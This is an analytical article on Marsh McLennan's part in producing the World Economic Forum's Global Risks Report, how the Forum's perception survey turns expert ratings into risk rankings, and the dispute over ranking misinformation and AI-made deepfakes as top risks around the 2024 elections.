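# Marsh McLennan's role in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report and its AI rankings

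## The report and what Marsh McLennan contributed to it

The Global Risks Report assesses dangers facing the whole world, such as war, extreme weather, inflation and the misuse of technology. The World Economic Forum, a not-for-profit foundation in Geneva, has published it every January since 2006. The Forum dates from 1971 and is best known for the meeting of politicians, executives and academics it hosts each January in the Swiss resort of Davos. The report usually comes out about a week before that meeting.

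Most readers know the report for its two ranked lists of risks, one for the next two years and one for the next ten, both based on a survey of experts and leaders. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, misinformation and disinformation came first on the two-year list, and adverse outcomes of AI technologies came sixth on the ten-year list. News stories about these results often named Zurich Insurance Group and Marsh McLennan. Insurance Journal, in *Extreme Weather and Misinformation Top Global Risks* (2024), reported that the Forum had prepared the report in partnership with both companies.

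Marsh McLennan is a New York insurance-broking and consulting group founded in 1905. *Marsh McLennan to rebrand to Marsh* (Consulting.us, 2025) lists its four businesses as Marsh (insurance), Guy Carpenter (reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves), Mercer (human resources and asset management) and Oliver Wyman (management consulting). A broker advises a client on what could go wrong and finds insurers willing to cover it, and the insurer bears the loss. Zurich is an insurer, so the two partners were on different sides of an insurance sale, though both benefit when clients take risk seriously. Marsh McLennan employs more people than Zurich, with a staff of more than 90,000, and its annual revenue is above $24 billion.

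The group has changed its name twice, which makes old credits confusing. It was Marsh & McLennan Companies, or MMC, until April 2021, then Marsh McLennan until January 2026, when it became Marsh. Brewer and Handley (2026) note in *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* that the latest change took effect on the day the Forum released that year's report.

### The partners from 2006 to 2024

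Marsh McLennan's page *A global collaboration* dates the company's work on the report to 2006, the year of the first edition. The cover of the second edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), lists as collaborators Citigroup, MMC, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the risk centre of the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania. Citigroup had replaced another bank, Merrill Lynch. Charles Emmerson of the Forum edited the text, and five MMC employees are listed as contributors. Another thirteen attended the workshops that fed into the report, among them a specialist in business continuity and the head of the Middle East programme at Kroll, then part of the group.

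Zurich is missing from the 2007 cover. It had joined by the following January, when Claims Journal (2008) listed it with MMC, Swiss Re, Citigroup and Wharton as the five organisations that had prepared the new edition. The same five names are on the cover of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009), and the Wharton School (2010) gave the same list a year later. Citigroup had left by the 2011 edition, for which Knowledge at Wharton, in *Re thinking risk at Davos* (2011), counted four partners. By the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), Swiss Re had also left, Wharton had moved to a separate list of academic advisers, and the South Korean conglomerate SK Group had joined. SK Group was no longer credited a year later, which left Marsh McLennan and Zurich for the 2023 and 2024 editions. Of the companies involved, only Marsh McLennan had been there from the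 beginning.

### What the firm did in 2024

The World Economic Forum's website used the line "In partnership with Marsh McLennan and Zurich Insurance Group" for the 2024 edition. This could mean anything from a logo to joint authorship. The credits inside the edition are more specific.

In the preface to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), Saadia Zahidi, a managing director of the Forum, thanked the two firms for their contributions "in shaping the themes and narrative of the report". She applied the phrase "core team that developed this report" only to three Forum employees. In the acknowledgements at the back, the Forum offered "special gratitude" to Richard Smith-Bingham of Marsh McLennan and John Scott of Zurich "for their contributions throughout the planning and drafting of the report". This is the strongest evidence that Marsh McLennan contributed to the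 text itself, because taking part throughout planning and drafting involves much more than commenting on a late draft.

Smith-Bingham also sat on the report's advisory board, where he and Scott held two of the 25 seats. Most of the others went to academics and to people from international bodies, charities and research institutes. The Forum thanked John Doyle, Marsh McLennan's chief executive, and named 28 more of the firm's employees, compared with nine from Zurich. It did not say what, or how much, any of the 28 had contributed.

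Marsh McLennan helped write the report and also helped explain it to journalists. Carolina Klint, the firm's chief commercial officer for Europe, spoke beside Zahidi and Scott at the London press conference on 10 January 2024, as she had at the launches of the two previous editions. *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns* (Snape, 2024) reports her warning that AI-driven misinformation could call the legitimacy of elected governments into question and lead to riots, strikes or worse.

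The Forum describes the Global Risks Perception Survey as its "premier source of original global risks data" and puts only its own name under the charts that show the results. It thanked the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, for help in distributing the 2024 questionnaire. Nothing in the credits connects Marsh McLennan with running the survey or working out the scores, and the respondents, not the firm, ranked misinformation first. The firm's own material can obscure this. *WEF EU Members Top 5 Risks 2025* (2025), a set of Marsh McLennan slides, reproduces the two lists from the following year's survey above a source line that ends "Marsh McLennan analysis", but the order of the risks is exactly the Forum's.

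### The change of credit in 2025

A year later, the arrangement had ended. The cover of *The Global Risks Report 2025* lists no partners, and a short acknowledgement inside begins, "The Global Risks Report is produced exclusively by the World Economic Forum" (World Economic Forum, 2025). The Forum then thanks Marsh McLennan and Zurich as "longstanding partners on previous editions", whose inputs and guidance had been "invaluable over the last 20 years".

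The rest of the edition fits that wording. Zahidi mentioned neither firm in her preface. Smith-Bingham and Scott stayed on the advisory board, but the Forum now listed them as "formerly Marsh McLennan" and "formerly Zurich Insurance Group" respectively. The list of partner employees was gone, and the acknowledgements named no current employee of Marsh McLennan. Zurich kept a small presence through its chief risk officer, Peter Giger, who belonged to a network of risk officers that the Forum consulted.

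*The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026) repeated the acknowledgement almost word for word, with "Marsh" in place of the old name. The firm also returned to the advisory board that year. The edition's online credits, also titled *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), list Erick Gustafson of Marsh and Giger of Zurich among the board's 25 members. Gustafson had been one of the 28 employees thanked in 2024.

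The Forum did not explain the change in either edition, nor did the companies in their accompanying press releases. By January 2025, both people who had helped plan and draft the 2024 edition had left their firms. Their departures may be related to the change, or the timing may be a coincidence.

Marsh McLennan no longer produces the report jointly with the Forum, but it is still a Strategic Partner, a status that it shares with about a hundred other large companies and that does not depend on the report. In *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), a press release for Sweden, Mercer used that title for Marsh McLennan and Zurich and said that both had taken part in the launch press conference that morning. Doyle then sat on the Davos panel about the 2025 findings, according to Digital Watch's *Global Risks 2025* (2025). A year later, in *Global business challenged by rapid emergence of a new age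 of competition* (2026), Marsh similarly called itself and Zurich "strategic partners" of the Forum and members of its advisory board, and attributed the report to the Forum's Global Risks Initiative. These descriptions are consistent with "produced exclusively", because a company can be a partner of the Forum and advise on the report without being one of its producers.

Many people missed the distinction. Marine Link wrote in *The Five Greatest Risks Facing the World in 2025* (2025) that the Forum had produced that edition "in collaboration with" the two firms, and in April 2026 Business Chief's *Geopolitics in Focus* (2026) still described the newest one as a partnership. For the rankings discussed here, the joint credit is correct for 2024 but out of date for 2025 and 2026.

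### The commercial interest

Marsh McLennan makes its money from organisations that pay for insurance or advice about risk, and it uses the report to reach them. On its page *The Global Risks Report*, the firm presents the 2025 edition to risk managers as an "essential guide" that will help them to "invest appropriately in resilience" and to make their case to senior executives. Guy Carpenter, its reinsurance arm, shared the 2024 edition with its own readers on its page *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). The comments that the firm's executives make at launch tend to lead towards things it sells. In the January 2025 release, Klint advised companies to strengthen their supply chains and to "invest in robust cybersecurity". According to Brewer and Handley, Doyle told CNBC in January 2026 that regulation should let insurance rates reflect the underlying risk.

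The firm is open about this, and there is nothing improper about a consultancy giving its clients a free report. John Drzik, a senior executive who had contributed to the 2007 edition, described the motive more mildly on the Forum's partner page, *Global Risks Initiative*, where he called the report "a valuable stimulus for discussions on resilience". It is harder to tell whether the firm's interest influenced the content.

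In 2008 the trade magazine Claims Journal wrote that the new edition had "a distinctly insurance industry flavor", and that it was no accident that three major insurance firms were involved, since they would end up underwriting the risks. In fact, Swiss Re and Zurich would underwrite them, while Marsh would arrange the cover. The magazine wasn't complaining, but passages in the 2007 edition support its observation. The pages on terrorism draw on a survey of Marsh's clients, among whom the share with terrorism cover rose from 23% in mid-2003 to 64% at the end of 2005, and they recommend renewing terrorism insurance schemes due to expire in 2007. The list of 23 core global risks includes "liability regimes", the legal rules that decide who pays damages, which perhaps matter mainly to insurers. The proposals on climate change include a call for financial structures to "leverage global insurance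 capacities".

These ideas may all have been sensible, and a broker knows more than most people about who buys terrorism cover. Still, they show that the text included a partner's data and proposals that suited its business. Something similar could plausibly have happened in 2024, when the firm again helped plan and draft the report.

An outsider cannot tell whether it did happen. The acknowledgements do not mention money or show which sentences Smith-Bingham wrote and which the Forum's staff wrote. They do not record who proposed the chapters on false information and on AI, or which suggestions the Forum turned down. They also do not make clear who drew up the list of risks that respondents had to rate, which matters because a risk left off the questionnaire cannot be ranked.

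Some checks limit the firm's influence, though they are stronger for the rankings than for the text. For the rankings, the Forum runs the survey and publishes its questions and method, and 1,490 people responded for the 2024 edition. For the text, it also drew on more than 160 outside experts. Even if that total includes all 28 of the Marsh McLennan employees, they make up less than a fifth of it. Others came from competitors of Zurich such as AXA and Munich Re, from universities and United Nations agencies, and, on AI, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on the technology's dangers.

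In 2025, after the two firms stopped co-producing the report, misinformation stayed first on the two-year list and adverse outcomes of AI stayed sixth on the ten-year list. This suggests that the firms had not been pushing the AI-related risks up the lists, since the rankings would probably have moved once they stopped. It is only weak evidence, because the Forum kept both items on the questionnaire under their 2024 names, and any influence the firms had over that choice would have carried over.

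## How the survey turns opinions into a ranking

The Forum sends its Perception Survey to people in its network each August or September. It fixes a list of risks, asks respondents to rate how severe each one is, and ranks the risks by average rating. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, but it is harder to establish who answers and what they take "severity" to mean.

### The respondents and the list of risks

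The World Economic Forum surveys what it calls its multistakeholder communities, meaning the academics, executives, officials and charity leaders it already deals with. According to the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022*, that year's survey also went to the Global Shapers (the Forum's network of young people), the professional contacts of the report's advisory board and members of the Institute of Risk Management. Board members could therefore affect who took part. IISD's *Environmental Hazards Feature in 2020 Global Risk Report* puts the number of recipients for the 2020 edition at about 800. The method notes for 2024 to 2026 give only the number of responses, so readers cannot work out a response rate.

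All respondents rate the same list of risks, each with a name and a short definition. To qualify, a risk must be a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) listed 32 risks, the 2024 edition listed 34, and each edition since has listed 33. Respondents can write in a risk they think is missing, but the published rankings cover only the Forum's list.

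The Forum rewrote much of that list for 2024. It added seven risks, including censorship and surveillance, and removed items about failures of governance, such as the failure to mitigate climate change. It also gave AI its own entry. AI had previously been part of a broader item on frontier technologies, alongside biotechnology and quantum computing, so earlier years have no separate AI ranking to compare with the 2024 one.

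For 2025 the World Economic Forum added online harms to its list of risks, separated inequality from lack of economic opportunity, and merged terrorism into a wider item on armed conflict. For 2026 it reported only one change, renaming the cyber item. The definitions of misinformation and disinformation and of adverse outcomes of AI technologies were the same in 2024 and 2025, which makes their ranks in those two years easier to compare than most.

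### From ratings to ranks

For each risk, the World Economic Forum asks respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). In the 2024 edition, a person who rated everything made 68 judgements. The Forum then ranks the risks for each period by their average score, counting every respondent equally, whatever they know about the subject. Other parts of the questionnaire, on how risks trigger one another and which remedies might work, do not affect the ranks.

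Misinformation and disinformation, first on the two-year list in 2024, shows how this works. The share of respondents who gave it each rating was:

| Rating | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 16% | 15% | 23% | 21% | 16% | 7% | 1% |

Multiplying each rating by its share and adding up the results gives 464. The shares add up to 99 rather than 100 because of rounding, so the average is 464 ÷ 99, or 4.69, which the Forum published as 4.7.

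The middle of the scale is 4, so misinformation, the leading risk, scored only a little above it. Interstate armed conflict came fifth with 4.2, half a point behind misinformation, and the other three risks in the top five fell between them. If half the respondents had rated misinformation one point lower, the two would have tied. Respondents also disagreed a good deal about misinformation, which 31% rated 6 or 7 and 24% rated 3 or less.

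A rank also doesn't measure the level of concern. In the 2023 edition, the top risk, the cost-of-living crisis, scored 5.5, and the top ten averaged 5.2. In 2024 the top ten averaged 4.3, and misinformation came first with a score well below the previous year's top-ten average. The Forum mentions the drop in an endnote but does not explain it. Respondents may have been less worried in general, or the new list and wording may have changed how they used the scale.

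### Severity without probability

The survey asks people to rate how severe each risk would be, but no longer asks them to rate how likely it is. For the 2020 edition, the World Economic Forum asked for separate ratings of likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5, so readers could distinguish a likely but minor risk from an unlikely but disastrous one. They can't do this with a single severity score.

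Respondents may be factoring in probability when they rate severity. The phrase "likely impact" could mean the damage a risk would do if it happened, or that damage weighted by its probability. The results suggest that many people use something like the second meaning. In the 2020 edition, weapons of mass destruction came second by impact and natural disasters came seventh. In 2024 the nearest items on the ten-year list, biological, chemical or nuclear hazards and non-weather-related natural disasters, came 26th and 33rd out of 34. The items are not identical, but respondents probably marked these risks down as unlikely, rather than deciding that a nuclear attack would do less harm than pollution, which came tenth. If so, the severity score combines impact and probability, and each respondent weighs them differently.

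In either case, the ranking is not a forecast, and a score of 4.7 does not translate into a percentage chance. In the preface to the 2026 edition, Zahidi wrote that the report "does not offer predictions", and the World Economic Forum presents its contents as a range of possible futures.

### The samples

The three most recent surveys differed in size and, to some extent, in who answered.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
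|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 4 September to 9 October 2023 | 2 September to 18 October 2024 | 12 August to 22 September 2025 |
| Responses received | 1,852 | 1,112 | 1,564 |
| Responses used | 1,490 | 909 | 1,302 |
| Respondents who rated severity | 1,312 | 780 | 1,105 |
| From business | 48% | 36% | 38% |
| From Europe | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| From Northern America | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Only people who rated severity count toward the two-year and ten-year lists, and there are 12% to 15% fewer of them than the headline figure. Their number is an upper limit for any single risk, because the Forum counts everyone who rated at least one. Its quality checks are light. It removes duplicates and keeps any response with at least one substantive answer and at least two minutes spent, which is short for a questionnaire with more than 60 severity ratings.

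About 56% of respondents each year came from Europe or Northern America. In the 2024 edition, 8% came from Sub-Saharan Africa and 5% from Eastern Asia, which includes China and Japan. About six in ten respondents were men in all three years.

Who answers the survey can change the results. For the 2024 current-year list, 55% of respondents under 40 picked the cost-of-living crisis, compared with 28% of those aged 60 or over, so an older sample would have put it lower. The share of respondents from business fell by 12 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Some changes in rank between those editions may therefore come from differences in who answered rather than changes in opinion.

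The usual formula for a poll's margin of error does not suit this survey, because it assumes that chance alone decided who was in the sample. The Forum chose whom to approach, and those people chose whether to reply. If people who worry about false information were keener to answer, or more common in the Forum's network, the average score for misinformation would be too high by an amount that nobody can calculate, and a larger sample would not fix it. For 2024, the formula gives that score a margin of about 0.08 of a point either way, which would make a lead of half a point look decisive, but the margin does not account for this possible bias. It is also unclear which population the sample is meant to represent, since there is no register of the world's experts and leaders.

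### The current-year list

The current-year list comes from a separate question about likelihood. Respondents choose what is "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" in the coming year, and the Forum counts the choices.

For 2024, respondents could choose up to five risks from a special list of 20, which were worded differently from those on the main list. Most used nearly all their choices, and extreme weather came first with 66%. For 2025, the World Economic Forum allowed only one choice, from the main list of 33. State-based armed conflict came first with 23%, and extreme weather was second with 14%.

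The percentages from before and after this change are not comparable, so the drop from 66% to 14% does not mean that people had become less worried about the weather. The ranks are not safely comparable either, because a risk can rank high with five choices by being many people's third or fourth concern, but with one choice it has to be their first.

The Forum explained the new question in its appendix but still wrote in the main text that armed conflict had "climbed from #8 to #1". Concern about war probably had grown, because 23% of respondents made it their only choice, a much stronger result than the 25% who had included it among five a year earlier. But part of the climb came from the new question, and part from a broader definition of armed conflict, which covered conflict between states in 2024 and added civil wars, coups and terrorism in 2025. The broader definition also affects the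 two-year list, where armed conflict rose from fifth to third.

Rankings of false information are similarly hard to compare. The 2024 current-year list had an item for "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", but the main list, used since 2025, does not mention AI in the item's name. The item's move from second to fourth on the current-year list is therefore not good evidence that concern fell. The Forum kept the same question for 2026, so comparisons between the 2025 and 2026 editions are more reliable. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers tariffs and sanctions, rose from third to first between those editions.

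### The Executive Opinion Survey

The Forum also publishes results from its Executive Opinion Survey, a much larger survey with a different question. More than 11,000 business leaders take part each year, from 113 economies for the 2024 edition, 121 for 2025 and 116 for 2026, or roughly 90 to 100 people per economy on average. From a list of 34 to 36 risks, they choose the five they consider the most likely major threats to their own country over the next two years. The Forum then ranks the risks in each country by how often they were chosen. For a group such as the European Union, it averages the countries' ranks, so a small country counts as much as a large one.

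This survey has no severity scale or ten-year question. Its respondents all work in business, and their answers tend to be more local and more economic. In the 2024 edition, executives in Australia, Brazil, Canada and Denmark all ranked an economic downturn first, while it came ninth on the Perception Survey's two-year list.

People sometimes confuse the two surveys. Kline's *World Economic Forum 2025 Risk Assessment* attributes the 2025 findings to more than 11,000 business leaders in 121 countries but gives the Perception Survey's fieldwork dates. The mistake makes the sample behind the global rankings look about 12 times larger than it was and leaves out the academics, officials and charity staff who made up most of it.

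### The record on past risks

Covid-19 is a test of the survey's ranking. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) came out on 15 January 2020, as the outbreak was becoming known. Its respondents had answered between 5 September and 22 October 2019, according to Adda247's *World Economic Forum releases the Global Risks Report 2020*. They ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact, and StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* pointed out that the risk was not in the top ten by likelihood. A year later, Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* reported that it ranked first by impact, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that it led the risks for the next two years.

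The rankings over time reveal more about the respondents' judgment than one surprise does, because unlikely things do happen. Respondents seem to have rated infectious disease highly when an outbreak was in the news and to have lost interest afterwards. StrategicRISK found only one earlier year in which infectious disease had reached the top five, 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic. Down To Earth also counts 2006, when people were worried about avian flu. By the 2024 edition, infectious disease was down to 23rd on the two-year list.

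The rankings of other risks have followed the same pattern. The cost-of-living crisis led the two-year list in the 2023 edition, after a year of high inflation. By the 2025 edition, inflation, the closest item still on the questionnaire, was in the bottom third of the current-year list. The World Economic Forum noted in 2025 that armed conflict, by then the leading current-year risk, had been "overlooked as a leading two-year risk two years ago". That earlier survey was conducted in autumn 2022, several months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

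The 2025 edition reviews the report's first 20 years, and its main finding is about the environment. Extreme weather has been in the top six on the ten-year list every year since 2014, and biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025. Worries about conflict were also high for much of the period, and the Forum considers them "validated" by the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan. Opinions about technological risks were among the most changeable, partly because the risks listed kept changing. The 2006 list, for example, included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields.

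The review is a useful history of opinion, but it does not test accuracy. The Forum calculated each risk's average rank and how much the rank varied, without checking the old lists against what happened. The review mentions the pandemic but does not discuss where infectious disease had ranked beforehand. One of its explanations also looks wrong. It suggests that armed conflict rose from 24th to seventh between 2010 and 2011 partly because of the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011. If those years refer to editions, as they appear to elsewhere in the review, the 2011 ranking was published two months before the war started.

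On this evidence, the ten-year list is a fair guide to slow trends that experts already know about, such as climate change. The shorter-term lists reflect recent events and have given little warning of new ones.

### Criticism and the Forum's answer

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report* objected that respondents rank risks outside their own field. An environmental activist, for instance, may rank geopolitical risks too low. The review also complained that 73% of respondents were men and that too few were young. The gender balance has since improved, and women made up 40% of respondents in the 2026 edition. The objection about expertise still applies, because the Forum records each respondent's area of expertise but gives a virologist and a banker the same weight on infectious disease.

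Some criticism has come from Zurich, one of the report's former partners. *Misperceptions of Risk* (Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach, 2024), written while all three were at Zurich, argued that perceptions of risk must match the actual data for risk management to work. Scott had worked on that year's edition of the report, so the criticism was hardly hostile.

The Forum's answer is mostly to describe the survey as a measure of perceptions. It also uses interviews and workshops with specialists to help interpret the results. In the 2025 preface, Zahidi defended foresight based on "informed, expert views" as critical for planning. The Forum uses the term "under-the-radar risk" for a danger that new evidence suggests is greater than its survey scores indicate. This is a reasonable defence of the report as a whole, but the specialists' views do not alter the ranks, which come only from the averages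 and counts.

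## Misinformation and disinformation, first on the two-year list in 2024 and 2025

Misinformation and disinformation ranked first on the two-year list in the 2024 edition, up from 16th a year earlier. It stayed first in 2025 and dropped to second in 2026. Its ten-year rank has barely changed.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year list | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Ten-year list | 5th | 5th | 4th |

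Two changes between the 2023 and 2024 editions may explain the jump of 15 places. Respondents for the 2023 edition answered in autumn 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By the next survey, a year later, most respondents had probably seen how easily AI could produce plausible text. The Forum had also rewritten much of its list of risks, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

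According to *Misinformation Becomes Top Global Risk* (2024), in the public-relations trade publication O'Dwyer's, respondents from universities and business in 2024 ranked misinformation as the top risk for the next two years, while those from governments and international organisations ranked it second. Only the academics put it in their top five for the next ten years.

Geoeconomic confrontation replaced misinformation at the top of the two-year list in 2026, after ranking 14th in 2024 and ninth in 2025. The Forum remained concerned about misinformation, which a World Economic Forum (2026) article that March called "seemingly the risk that catalyses or worsens all other risks on the list".

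### What respondents were rating

Neither the item's name nor its definition mentions AI. The World Economic Forum defined it for the 2024 survey as false information, deliberate or not, that persists, spreads widely in the media and makes the public much more distrustful of "facts and authority". A politician's lie on television counts as much as a deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or recording made with AI) if it spreads far enough.

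The definition also requires that the false information change people's minds, so respondents were not rating the severity of false information that nobody believes. Much of the later dispute is about how often false information changes people's minds.

AI did appear on the 2024 current-year list, where 53% of respondents chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", second to extreme weather at 66%. That list had no entry for false information made in other ways, so someone worried about false information in general would have had to pick the AI version. The 53% therefore does not show how many people were worried about AI in particular. The wording may also have made respondents think of AI when they rated the two-year item, although the published results can't confirm this.

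### How AI became part of the story

In the 2024 edition's chapter on false information, the World Economic Forum argued that AI had removed the need for special skills, so almost anyone could clone a voice or build a counterfeit website. It said the results would become harder for both people and detection software to spot. It also expected campaigns to target particular groups, often through private messaging services such as WhatsApp, and social media companies to struggle to keep up with several campaigns at once.

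The chapter applied this argument to elections. Its main concern was that voters would stop accepting the winner as legitimate, more than that fakes would change who won. That loss of legitimacy could lead to protests, violence or even terrorism. Governments might then use false information as an excuse for censorship. The Forum also noted that raising doubts about a genuine recording could be enough, without any fakes.

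To show the scale of the danger, the Forum wrote that close to three billion people would go to the polls over the next two years. This figure seems too high because it appears to include children and others who could not vote. The accompanying map gives whole populations, such as 1.4 billion for India and nearly 340 million for the United States, and the figures for its eight places add up to about 2.9 billion.

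Journalists then combined the ranking and its explanation into one claim. In *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*, Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press that false information "supercharged with cutting-edge artificial intelligence" was the top immediate risk to the world economy. Chan quoted Marsh McLennan's Carolina Klint as saying that people could use AI "to do deepfakes and to really impact large groups". The technology site SiliconANGLE (2024) likewise reported that the Forum had put "AI-powered misinformation and disinformation" ahead of climate change and war.

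The Forum's own wording encouraged readers to mistake the misinformation ranking for a ranking of AI. A World Economic Forum (2024) article on the ten-year list put misinformation fifth, "followed by other adverse outcomes of AI technologies" in sixth. The word "other" suggests that misinformation is one of AI's effects, but the survey treated the two as separate risks. Respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI technologies 29th out of 34 over two years, so they probably did not mean to name AI as the most urgent danger.

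Writing for Euronews, Thomas (2025) presented the 2025 edition's survey of opinions as a prediction, reporting that misinformation "will be the top risk to countries around the world".

### Executives' views of their own countries

The business leaders who answered the Executive Opinion Survey for the 2024 edition were often less worried about misinformation at home. The World Economic Forum published their rankings for places with elections coming up:

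| Place | Rank of misinformation and disinformation |
|---|---|
| India | 1st |
| United States | 6th |
| European Union | 8th |
| United Kingdom | 11th |
| Mexico | 11th |
| Indonesia | 18th |
| South Africa | 22nd |

Executives were judging threats to their own country, and an executive in South Africa might reasonably have had more immediate worries than misinformation and disinformation, so these ranks do not contradict the global one.

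The third-person effect, people's tendency to think others are easier to fool than themselves, may also explain part of the gap. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites evidence that this effect is central to fears about misinformation. It could lead people to rate the danger to the world above the danger at home. Testing this properly would require asking the same respondents both questions.

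### The dispute over its importance

The 2024 ranking started an argument within days. The American pollster and commentator Nate Silver called the Forum's experts "idiots". *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, compared the concern to earlier moral panics, in which elites feared giving ordinary people more of a voice. Cato also misreported the top item as misinformation "powered by artificial intelligence".

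Researchers who study persuasion had more substantial objections. Several months before the ranking came out, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, examined three common fears about generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video): that it would make false information more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They judged all three overblown. Simon and Altay revisited the question in 2025 with more evidence.

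On quantity, they argue that false information has no effect unless people see it, and AI doesn't give people more time to read it. The internet already holds far more false material than anyone reads. They cite a review by Budak and colleagues, who found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low and concentrated among a small group with strong reasons to look for it.

On quality, Simon and Altay point out that crude methods already work. Someone who wants to believe a claim will accept an old photograph with a misleading caption, and a blurry video from a trusted broadcaster is more persuasive than a perfect one from a stranger. On personalisation, they cite experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts in which the AI model GPT-4 tailored political messages to individuals. These messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than untailored ones.

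All three arguments rest on the finding that political persuasion is hard. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Nine further experiments of their own gave the same average. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. If well-funded professional campaigns achieve so little, anonymous fakes seem unlikely to do much better.

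This is good evidence about elections, but less so about other subjects. Most voters in a general election already support a party, whereas few people have a settled opinion about a new vaccine. The advertising experiments also tested one-way messages. Simon and Altay acknowledge research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but reply that the participants were paid to talk to it and that only 7% of people in a 2025 survey used generative AI for news. The survey point will become weaker if more people turn to chatbots for news.

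The ranking's defenders concentrate on health and trust. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden and the philosopher Andy Norman answered Silver with figures on Covid-19 in *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* (Scientific American, February 2024). Before the pandemic, registered Republicans and Democrats died at equal rates. Once vaccines were widely available, excess death rates were up to 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was widest in the counties with the lowest vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest. They also cite research linking frequent false statements about the vaccines on Fox News to lower vaccination among its viewers.

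These figures are strong evidence that refusing the vaccine led to deaths, but weaker evidence that false information caused the refusals. Distrust of the government may have led people both to avoid the vaccine and to choose news programmes that agreed with them. Even if false information did cause the refusals, most of it in this example came from politicians and broadcasters, without help from AI.

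The academic exchange that followed was about this question of cause. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. A commentary on their work, *Misinformation is a symptom*, agreed that misinformation deserves attention and that it shapes the particular false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But it argued that this does not show that those beliefs make people refuse vaccines, because polarisation and mistrust could cause both the belief and the refusal.

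*Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024) calls the choice between symptom and cause a false dichotomy, which seems right. Mistrust can make people receptive to a false claim, and the claim can then deepen their mistrust or give them a reason to act on it. The Forum's respondents took a similar view in 2024, when they judged misinformation and societal polarisation the most strongly connected pair of risks on the list. But that is another opinion from the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

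Neither side has shown whether misinformation deserved first place. The sceptics give good reasons to doubt that false information decides elections, and the defenders give reasons to think it can do serious damage elsewhere. But testing the ranking would require comparing the harm from false information with the harm from extreme weather, which came second, or war between states, which came fifth.

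### The warning and the 2024 elections

The two-year period covered by the 2024 edition ended in early 2026, so some of the World Economic Forum's statements about elections can be checked. It had warned that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". There is much more evidence about the amount of AI-made material in circulation than about its effect on voters.

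Simon and Altay collected counts from several organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute (a British research body), the News Literacy Project (an American education charity), the fact-checkers Logically Facts and the social media company Meta. All of them found little AI-made material:

| Place | What was counted | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
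| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | The same, for both elections together | 11 cases |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |

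The numbers are probably somewhat too low. Fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, and they can spot a fake video more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot. Meta also had an interest in reporting a small figure for its own platforms. Still, the counts come from different countries and methods, and the undercounting would have to be enormous for the true volume to match what people had feared.

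India is a useful case because its executives had ranked misinformation first. The low share of AI-made messages doesn't prove them wrong, since the risk they ranked covered false information of every kind. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said, "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections," and added that politicians supplied plenty of it.

Much of the AI material that did appear was not meant to deceive. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their study, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, in December 2024. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of the winning presidential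 candidate, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses.

For each of the other 39 cases, four of which were financial scams, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. For example, a recorded phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and a human impersonator could have made the same recording. This is a fair point about single fakes but less convincing for large campaigns, because a few hundred dollars each becomes expensive when someone wants thousands of different ones.

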